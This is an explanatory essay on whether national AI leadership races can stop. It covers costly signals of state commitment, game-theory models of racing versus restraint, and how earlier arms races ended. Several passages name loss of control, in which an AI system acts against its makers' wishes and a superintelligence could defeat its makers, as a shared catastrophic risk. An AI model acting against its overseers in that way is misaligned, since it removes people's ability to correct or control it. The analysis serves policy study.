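# Why National Races for AI Leadership May Not Stop, and How State Commitment Is Gauged

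## What an AI leadership race is, and what it would mean for it to stop

Artificial intelligence (AI) leadership means being ahead of other states in building AI systems, using them, or setting the rules for them. Many governments pursue it as a source of wealth and military power, and American politicians in particular describe the pursuit as a race with China. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, September 2026) quotes President Donald Trump as wanting to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins." Many people believe that no government will leave such a race, but whether they are right depends largely on what counts as racing, leading and stopping.

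The word "race" has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, which the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out in *Against racing to AGI*, a state races to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all human cognitive work, if it acts on frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, mainly to get there before others. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. They add that a race needs a goal that someone can reach, so countries that constantly compare their economic growth are not in a "GDP race". They doubted, in 2025, that an AGI race in this sense had begun. Officials use the word more loosely, for almost any contest in which one state sets its pace by another's. America's 2025 AI Action Plan, for example, is titled *Winning the Race*.

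### Who competes, and for what

The United States and China compete at the frontier of AI, but most other states have more modest aims. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Max Scott, a former American diplomat, writes that India and Brazil have built their national strategies around needs such as farming and health care, that Kenya and Rwanda have passed laws to keep data under local control, and that the European Union hopes to set the world's benchmark for safety rules. R. David Edelman, a technology official in the Obama White House, said on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that Europeans also fear their companies might build on an American model and then lose access to it if Washington imposed export controls. A government can spend heavily to reduce that risk without hoping to overtake another country.

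Companies build most frontier models, and they have their own reasons to hurry. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that companies' timelines and incentives can diverge from those of their governments. Miles Brundage, another contributor, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have policies under which they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. American labs would therefore face some pressure to race each other even if China had no AI industry.

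Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think this gap between firms and governments matters less than it seems, partly because a government can buy what its companies make, and partly because foreign governments may see a close link where there is only a loose one. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which made the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. Still, a government isn't bound by a company's decision to slow down, and if it wants to slow down itself, it has to get its companies to do the same.

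Leadership can mean having the best models, spreading AI furthest through the economy and the armed forces, or setting the technical standards that others follow. People who promote the race idea tend to treat these as one thing. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) lists research breakthroughs, standards and AGI as the things they expect a winner to achieve. But a country can have one kind of leadership without the others. Edelman gives the example of 5G, the mobile network technology. The United States rolled it out widely, but its security officials still ended up relying on hardware made elsewhere because other countries had done better at standards and manufacturing.

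The two leading powers also have different priorities. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, describes American labs as fixated on AGI and Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously and want it in factories, hospitals and government offices. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and physical products such as cars and robots, though the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, the security analysts Kahl and Mitre count five separate races between the two countries and consider the American position stronger in the race for AGI than in the other four. A limit on one race would not necessarily limit the others. If both governments capped the training of frontier models, their armies and manufacturers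 could still compete to use existing ones.

### Three ways a race could stop

A race can stop in three ways: a final outcome settles the contest, one state halts, or the rivals agree on a limit. People who say the AI race will never stop often have only one of these in mind.

The space race had something close to an end state, because reaching orbit and landing on the Moon were public milestones. For AI, the usual candidate for an end state is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Patell and Guest consider it far from clear that such a lead is possible, since its holder would also have to prevent rivals from retaliating with unbearable force. Scott goes further and argues that AI development has no definitive endpoint.

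A state halts unilaterally when it stops or slows while its rival continues. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was about whether the country could safely do this. Jervis (1978) recounts in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates thought catastrophe all but certain "if we let the Russians get the super first", and they won the argument. A halt also differs from restraint in use, which Patell and Guest examine. Under such a policy, the United States would go on building powerful AI, possibly at full speed, but would find ways to assure other countries that it would not use the AI to threaten their survival.

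States reached agreements to regulate nuclear weapons even though the nuclear race had no finish line. Getting the bomb first did not settle that race for long. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American monopoly lasted just four years, and afterwards either side could always build one more warhead. So even if AI has no natural end, it does not follow that the competition must go on without limits. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are pessimistic about AI treaties for a different reason, which is how much inspections could reveal. An inspector can visit a nuclear power plant and learn little about a country's conventional forces, but checking an AI model might mean seeing the algorithms and training data on which both the country's companies and its armed forces depend.

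### Commitment, and how a state shows it

Commitment is a state's willingness to keep making sacrifices for AI leadership. It differs from capability, which is the ability to lead, and intent, which is what the state wants to achieve. A country with rich technology companies may be very capable even if its government would sacrifice little to stay ahead, while a poorer government may sacrifice a great deal and never come near the frontier. Outsiders easily confuse the three. Chinese labs, for instance, concentrate on efficient models partly because of state policy and partly because American export controls, which are limits on selling technology abroad, keep advanced chips from them. Their modest use of computing power is therefore weak evidence that Beijing does not want AGI, since they would probably use about as little if Beijing wanted AGI but could not get the chips.

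A government's statements about what it wants may be *cheap talk*, which is a statement that someone who didn't mean it could make just as easily. A *costly signal* is an act that reveals intent because a person or state without that intent would not accept the burden. For example, anyone selling a used car can say that the engine is sound. A seller who offers a year of free repairs is more believable, because someone who knew the engine was about to fail would expect to lose money on the offer.

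The standard example among states is mobilizing troops in a crisis. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) treats mobilization as *sinking costs*, because the state spends the money at the outset, whatever happens next. The alternative is *tying hands*, where leaders make a public commitment that will lose them support at home if they back down. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies these ideas to AI and adds two more kinds of signal. Installment costs fall due over time, as with continuing checks on the use of chips in data centres. Reducible costs come at the start, but the state can recover them depending on how it behaves later. CSET's examples mostly concern governments and companies that want to look careful, but the same logic applies equally to a racing state. For example, a government that bars its own chipmakers from a profitable foreign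 market accepts lost sales as a cost of its policy.

An expensive act is weak evidence of a government's resolve to lead if the government would have done it anyway, as when it subsidizes data centres to create jobs. Signals can also become unreliable when leaders change. Jervis observes that leaders cannot bind their successors, and Patell and Guest make the same point about American promises of restraint, which a later administration might not share. Public statements also differ in how much they commit a leader. Edelman regards much American race rhetoric as a justification that officials attach to policies after the fact, which would make it poor evidence of motive. Yet a president who has promised for years to beat China may find the promise awkward to drop. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, but a promise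 to stay ahead of one could well be harder to break.

### Why rivals might keep racing

Arguments that the race cannot stop usually borrow from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The best-known game is the *prisoner's dilemma*. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do.

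Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the argument for racing in the same form. In the table, a higher number means a better result for that state, and only the order of the numbers matters.

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **State A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is A's *dominant strategy*, the choice that does better whatever the other side does, and it is B's too. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

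The game changes if the reward for racing alone in the table falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because a state that wins in a hurry may end up with a system it cannot control. A now prefers to hold back if B does, but still prefers to race if B races. This is a *coordination game*, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. It has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Restraint is better for both players, but doubt about each other keeps them from it. Reassurance may be enough to solve this problem, whereas it achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because there each side would race even against a rival it trusted completely.

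So it matters a great deal which payoff table a government believes it faces, and governments can get this wrong. Jervis found a 1903 British army memo in which W. G. Nicholson weighed building a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, and if both built, and he favoured building. He did not mention the possibility that neither side would build, and this omission made the case for building look much stronger than it was.

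Rivals also doubt each other because many of the things a state does to protect itself make others less safe, a problem Jervis calls the *security dilemma*. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain saw it as a weapon aimed at itself. Kreps thinks AI makes this problem worse. States can count each other's missiles, but they can hardly assess the datasets, private code and computing clusters that a rival's AI progress depends on, so each side is inclined to assume the worst.

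In its strongest form, the claim is that each government fears the other's lead more than the danger they share, so none will stop. The shared danger is *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its makers' wishes in ways they can no longer correct. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, regard it as the one risk that earlier arms races did not have. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that governments might accept this risk because defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while misaligned AI is a prospective one. The paper defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. If safety work slows a state down, any state that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both cut safety to the minimum.

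The reasoning is valid, but the formula has no term for loss of control. A government that judged its security this way would race however great the shared danger became. The claim depends on whether real governments judge their security this way, and they may not. Their first reactions to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 do fit the claim. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Washington, Chinese state media and European governments all dismissed the idea within days.

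The claim also assumes that the other side has the same goal. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on building superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. If they are right, an all-out American effort to build it first could lead China to start competing for it.

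## Game-theory models of when states keep racing

Governments may differ on whether they fear a rival's lead more than a disaster. Formal models of AI races show how strong each fear must be for racing, or restraint, to be a government's better choice. The modeller assigns values to arriving first, arriving second and suffering a disaster, then works out which choices are stable. Nobody has measured these values, so the models cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

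### Early models of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of care, so a team that wins with a care level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

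The result depends on how many teams there are, how hostile they are to each other, and how much capability counts compared with corner-cutting. Hostility runs from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each sets its care at

care = importance of capability ÷ (hostility × number of teams),

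up to the maximum of 1. Suppose the importance of capability is 2, meaning that the most capable team possible gains twice as much from its skill as it could by dropping every precaution. With full hostility, two teams take complete care and there is no disaster. Five teams take a care level of only 0.4, which makes a disaster 60% likely. If the five were half as hostile, the figure would fall to 20%.

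Armstrong and colleagues also found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. If capability matters equally in each case, the chance of disaster for two fully hostile teams rises from zero when they know nothing to 33% when each knows its own capability, and to about 42% when each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader has a reason to hurry if it knows its closest rival is just behind.

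*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) added the length of the race. It simulated a population of players who copy whatever strategies do well. Reckless players move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything a player earns on the way. If recklessness makes a player 1.5 times as fast, it spreads unless the risk of a setback is above about 78%, even though everyone would be better off being careful once the risk passes 33%. In a very long race, the steady earnings matter more than the prize. Careful players, and players who start carefully and then copy their opponent's last move, then displace the reckless ones at much lower levels of risk. So players who think the finish is near have more reason to be reckless.

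### First-mover advantage against a shared cost

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, applied the problem directly to two countries. They wrote for RAND, an American research organization. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk, and exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The model has four quantities:

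- *A* is the payoff for arriving first, such as influence over standards, new markets and military leverage.
- *B* is the payoff for arriving second and adopting what the other country has built.
- *c* is a cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates. It stands for misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.
- *x* is a cautious country's chance of arriving first against an accelerating one. It is less than half.

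If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates while its rival stays cautious raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Coming first rather than second is worth *A* − *B*, so accelerating raises the country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but also lowers it by *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is a coordination game.

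If *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.3, the gain from racing against a cautious rival is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The table shows one country's expected payoff in each situation at these values.

| | Both cautious | It races alone | Both race | It is cautious alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***c* = 1** | 7 | 7.2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| ***c* = 2** | 7 | 6.2 | 5 | 3.8 |

With *c* = 1, a country facing a cautious rival gets 7.2 by racing and 7 by holding back, so it races. With *c* = 2, it gets only 6.2 by racing, so it holds back. But if the rival is already racing, the country does better by racing too, by 6 to 4.8 when *c* = 1 and by 5 to 3.8 when *c* = 2. Mutual racing is therefore stable in both cases. Raising *c* to 1,000 would not change this, because a country that slowed down alone would still lose all of *c* and be less likely to arrive first.

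This result depends on a debatable assumption. In the model, both countries lose *c* whenever either one accelerates, even if the cautious country builds its safer AGI first. If they lost *c* only when an accelerated project won, a country that slowed down alone would have a 30% chance of averting the disaster, and in this example slowing down would beat racing once *c* exceeded 4. Whether a state should ever stop racing alone therefore depends on whether doing so could prevent the disaster.

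The race would also weaken if the second country could copy most of what the first had built. If *B* were 8 as a result, the gain from racing would fall from 1.2 to 0.4. By contrast, the arms-race formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* leaves out the shared danger, which amounts to setting *c* at zero.

### Racing round after round

Governments can change pace as AI develops, so Abraham and colleagues also studied a race that lasts many rounds. AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round. If it doesn't arrive, both countries collect an interim return from ordinary AI progress, such as better products or weapons, and play another round.

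In one version, each country picks a pace and keeps it until AGI arrives. If the chance that AGI does not arrive is 0.9 per round, the countries can expect nine rounds of interim returns. With *c* = 2, a country that races against a cautious rival gets 6.2 instead of 7 when AGI arrives, a loss of 0.8. Racing makes up that loss if it earns the country an extra 0.09 or so in each of the nine rounds, which is less than 1% of the prize for arriving first. If racing earns more than that, restraint fails. Two governments could therefore agree that the race to AGI was not worth running and still run it for the products and weapons they would get along the way. If caution earned more in the meantime, perhaps because customers trusted safer systems, a long wait would help sustain restraint.

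Restraint is much more stable when each country can respond to what the other does. Abraham and colleagues consider a *grim trigger*, an understanding that both will be cautious until one accelerates, after which both will accelerate for good. A cheater therefore has an advantage for only one round and then faces a racing rival for the rest of the game. Suppose that interim returns are the same when both race as when both hold back. With *c* = 2, a lone racer's extra return must now reach about 2.1 in a round before cheating is worthwhile, up from 0.09. Even with *c* = 1, the prisoner's dilemma, restraint survives unless the extra return exceeds about 0.98.

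The threat works only if there is likely to be a next round. Suppose racing is the better choice in any single round, and both countries know that the tenth will be the last. Neither can be punished after round ten, so both race in it. Since both will race in round ten anyway, neither has anything to lose by racing in round nine, and so on back to round one. If nobody knows which round is the last, this reasoning has no starting point. In a coordination game, countries can stay cautious despite a known end date, because each prefers caution even in the last round if its rival is cautious.

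A "round" in this model is in effect the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and to respond. With *c* = 1 and constant interim returns, restraint holds unless the chance of AGI arriving within a single round is above 83%. Slower detection makes each round longer, which makes AGI more likely to arrive within one.

### When losing control is worse than losing the race

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster can be at most as bad as a hated rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit. In its model, two states compete for superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 minus the *winner's advantage*, so if that advantage is 1, the loser gets nothing. The harm from a catastrophe is measured in safe wins, so a harm of 2 means that losing control is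 twice as bad as a safe win is good.

In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins has none. The 15% figure comes from surveys in which researchers gave widely varying answers. Racing also makes winning more likely. *Technological uncertainty* determines how much a lead in capability, or a decision to race, affects who wins. When uncertainty is low, even small advantages are decisive.

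The model has two thresholds for each state. It pauses alongside a pausing rival if the cost of catastrophe is at least

[*W* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^−*k*) × *q* − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival if the cost is at least

[*sW* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (e^*k* − 1) × *q* − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, *s* is the safety level of a racing state, *k* is (1 − *s*) divided by the uncertainty, and *q* is the state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. With *W* at 1, *s* at 0.85 and the uncertainty at 0.1, *k* is 1.5. When the states are equally capable, *q* is 0.5. When the capability gap is 0.2, *q* is about 0.12 for the leader and 0.88 for the laggard.

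| | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal states** | cost above 1.6 | cost above 8.9 |
| **Leader, gap of 0.2** | at any cost | cost above 1.4 |
| **Laggard, gap of 0.2** | cost above 3.6 | cost above 16.4 |

The thresholds for equal states are far apart because pausing alone reduces the risk of catastrophe so little. If one state pauses while the other races, the pausing state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, but the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be very bad.

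Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds". In *Preemption*, the only stable outcome is that both states race. *Trust* is a coordination game, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In *Safe Harmony*, both pause. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

At a cost of 2, the outcome depends on the capability gap. Equal states end up in Trust, since 2 lies between 1.6 and 8.9, but a gap of 0.2 produces Subversion. The cost is above the leader's threshold of 1.4, so the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and has more to fear from an accident. The cost is below the laggard's threshold of 3.6, so the laggard uses the pause to catch up. If the United States were the leader, it could have good reasons to pause and still find that China did not follow. Once the cost exceeds 3.6, the laggard pauses too,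 whereas equal states can keep racing each other as long as the cost is below 8.9.

The thresholds are sensitive to the assumed uncertainty. If it is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, and nobody knows which value is closer to the truth. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, but their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes, none of which quantifies the harm. They also say that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". Two of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The choice of numbers and the claim that opinion is moving towards a pause warrant more caution than the algebra, which anyone can check.

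### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that advocates of an American race to superintelligence have misdescribed the game. These advocates usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Others doubt this, but Katzke and Futerman accept it for the sake of argument and draw three conclusions from it. A nuclear-armed rival that expected such an advantage would have a reason to attack the data centres before the system was finished. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. And the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

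Katzke and Futerman argue that governments that understood all this would be in a coordination game, which they call a *trust dilemma*. They do not claim that a rational state would never race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. Suppose it also considers a Chinese superintelligence equally bad whether or not China can control it. A US government that cared only about survival would build, unless an agreement could bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

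This kind of argument works when the risk of disaster is high enough relative to the stakes. Suppose that a state racing against a paused rival is certain to get superintelligence, and that the project ends in disaster with probability *p*. If victory is a gain of *V* and disaster a loss of *D*, both relative to the present, racing alone is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*. This is negative when *p* is greater than *V* ÷ (*V* + *D*). The state therefore prefers to stay paused if *p* exceeds 50% when disaster is as bad as victory is good, 10% when it is nine times as bad, and 1% when it is 99 times as bad. Someone who thinks human extinction is vastly worse than winning is good needs to see only a small risk to conclude that the race is a stag hunt.

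This formula does not include how bad losing the race would be, because a rival that has paused cannot win. But the severity of defeat matters a great deal if the state is unsure whether its rival has paused. Suppose *p* is 15% and disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, the state should pause when it is at least 63% confident that its rival will. If defeat is three times as bad, it needs to be at least 77% confident. Fear of defeat can therefore keep both sides racing, although it cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

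Models differ widely in how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, but their argument works only if the racer gets it.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11% chance that its rival will. The figure is 60% in the RAND example with *c* = 2, and 79% in the model by Roussel and colleagues, for equal states and a cost of 2. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if verification is far from perfect. That is much more plausible at 11% than at 79%, and they chose their payoffs only as an illustration.

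In the RAND model, the confidence each government needs that the other will hold back is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) ÷ *c*. It falls as the shared cost, *c*, rises, from 100% at the border with the prisoner's dilemma to 10% when *c* is 12. Classifying the race as a coordination game therefore doesn't establish that states will stop racing. Just past the border, two governments that both wanted restraint would still need to be almost certain that the other would hold back.

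The two camps use the same mathematics but disagree about the size of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, raise the value of not racing from 3 to 5 after considering the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. Since racing alone is worth 4 in their table, this change turns their prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, is more pessimistic about the basic game. The United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but the dominant outcome is that they sabotage each other. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeated play could support restraint if each side's behaviour depended on the other's. When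 Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible. In all of these games, governments have a reason to stop only if the shared danger is large and they take it into account.

### Races without a finish, and rivals who cheat

In most of these models, the race ends when somebody builds AGI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that has no set end. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI. Better AI raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's. But whenever the more capable AI is ahead of the safety research, and only then, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

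If the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. At intermediate risk, racing is stable, but so is *pacing*, in which both firms advance only as fast as safety research does. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development. The intermediate range then runs from a hazard of 0.5 to 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader facing a racing rival earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit flow if it keeps racing, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up. Racing therefore remains stable, although slowing down would reduce the leader's earnings by only 1.5%.

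Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a longer lead before its rival responds, and so has more reason to break an understanding. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing more about rivals increases the danger seems to conflict with this, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot react to each other, whereas players who can punish a breach need to be able to see it.

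Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculated how likely detection must be to deter cheating on an agreement to pause AI development. The model is a prisoner's dilemma between two governments, either of which could continue development in secret. Each gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it alone advances, 1 if both race and 0.6 if only the other advances. A government caught cheating gets 1, because the other restarts its own programme. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%. Gan points out that a government that cheated at that threshold would still succeed 68% of the time, so a state that thought its survival was at stake would probably want much better monitoring.

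Monitoring also becomes more expensive as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding computing capacity while their AI stands still, so a country that cheats could catch up with the leader faster as time passes. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause and less than six months after two years. Inspectors then have less time to find a breach and must look harder. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

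For comparison, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause by the United States and China. Gan's dates do not show that such a pause would fail, because Gan says that no evidence guides the values the model gives to survival and control, and the speed of catching up comes from a scenario. The example does show that an agreement both sides willingly sign may need cheaper monitoring or a planned restart to last. Mutual racing remains stable even when monitoring works, so better inspections make a pause possible but do not guarantee that governments will choose one.

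### What the models leave out

Abraham and colleagues assume that a country can set the pace of its companies, and Roussel and colleagues treat each nation as a single rational actor. Real decisions result from many smaller contests. Roussel and colleagues observe that the four-year American presidential election cycle may favour policies that are irrational for the country in the long run. A company may also receive much of the reward for arriving first while bearing only a small part of the harm from a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count a disaster only as lost profit, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

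More competitors would probably make restraint harder. Roussel and colleagues expect that with more states, a pause would make sense in a narrower range of conditions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed (summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026).

The models also tend to assume that both sides see the same danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, gives both players the same rate of learning how to make AI safe. In the main RAND model, both countries agree about *c*. Suppose instead that one government believes *c* is 2 and the other believes it is 1. The government that sees less danger will race whatever its rival does. The more worried government knows this and will race as well, since it prefers 5 to 3.8. One optimistic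 government is therefore enough to keep both racing, even if evidence of danger has persuaded the other. A government that only suspects its rival is optimistic may also race.

Ending the game when AGI arrives may exaggerate the importance of arriving first. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state that lost the race might later build its own superintelligence, which would create another chance of catastrophe and might change what each state should do beforehand. Abraham and colleagues mention a possible second-mover advantage, in which the state that arrives later benefits from the first one's efforts. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause can overtake a leader that waits it out. The leader still reaches the final level of capability first after it restarts, so cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

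The word "pause" is misleading in the model by Roussel and colleagues, because when both states pause, one of them still wins and gets superintelligence safely. The model therefore compares a hasty race with a careful one, whereas under a moratorium nobody would build superintelligence for the time being. The difference matters most for a state thinking of stopping alone. In the model, a state would pause alone only because it could still win, and win without a catastrophe. Against a racing rival of equal capability, it does so 18% of the time.

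If a state that paused really stopped instead, a lone racer would be certain to win. With the same 15% risk and winner's advantage of 1, and with the present situation worth 0.5 to each state, each would prefer to stay halted alongside a halted rival if the harm from a catastrophe were above about 2.3, compared with 1.6 before. But neither would ever halt alone, however great the harm, because the racing rival would create the same 15% risk anyway. The RAND model gives the same result for the same reason.

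That changes if two racing projects are more dangerous than one, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues leave for future work. If the risk were 30% with two racers and 15% with one, a state would do better to halt alone once the loss from catastrophe exceeded about 2.3.

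## How earlier arms races ended, and how simulated AI races play out

Past arms races are better evidence of how governments weigh victory against disaster than formal models are, because governments quit some races and agreed to limit others. Role-playing exercises are weaker evidence, but they are about AI.

### What ended five earlier races

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all others obsolete, including Britain's own. That gave Germany a chance to compete almost from scratch. When Germany sped up its shipbuilding, Britain responded in 1909 by committing to eight new ships in a single year. By August 1914 Britain had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers in service, and Germany had 17.

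Germany had stopped trying to catch up by then. Russia and France were strengthening their armies, and the German government decided that it needed soldiers more than ships. Its naval spending fell from over half of its army spending in 1911 to about a third in 1913. Talks had already failed, because Germany would slow down only if Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war. Germany therefore left the naval race without an agreement and put the money into an arms race on land. A state might likewise leave the AI race to focus on another contest, but AI would be useful in most of those contests.

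After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had naval building programmes they could hardly afford. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the other delegations by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 ships, some of them half built, totalling nearly 1.9 million tons. The 1922 treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

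The treaty did not provide for inspections, but a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. A bigger problem was that the treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers until another treaty limited those in 1930. Japan, which resented its smaller share, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

The race to the Moon ended because the United States won it in July 1969. American spending had peaked well before then, and NASA's share of the federal budget fell from about 4.4% in 1966 to 2.3% in 1969 and 1% in 1975. The Soviet Moon rocket failed in all four of its test launches, and Moscow dropped the programme and denied that it had been racing. AGI, by contrast, has no agreed definition and may arrive gradually, as Scott observes. A rival could therefore doubt a government's claim to have reached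 it.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit weapons they could count, and each checked the other's compliance by satellite. The SALT I agreement froze land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each, later cut to one site. But SALT I did not limit warheads, and a single American Minuteman III missile could carry three. Both sides went on adding warheads, and the world's nuclear stockpile did not peak until 1986, at about 70,000 warheads.

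The limits on missile defence lasted until the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon notes that this withdrawal seems to have encouraged Russia to develop weapons that a missile shield cannot stop. One is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself over long distances.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States gave up little, since it could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union then signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned such weapons but provided no inspectors to check compliance, and secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from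 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

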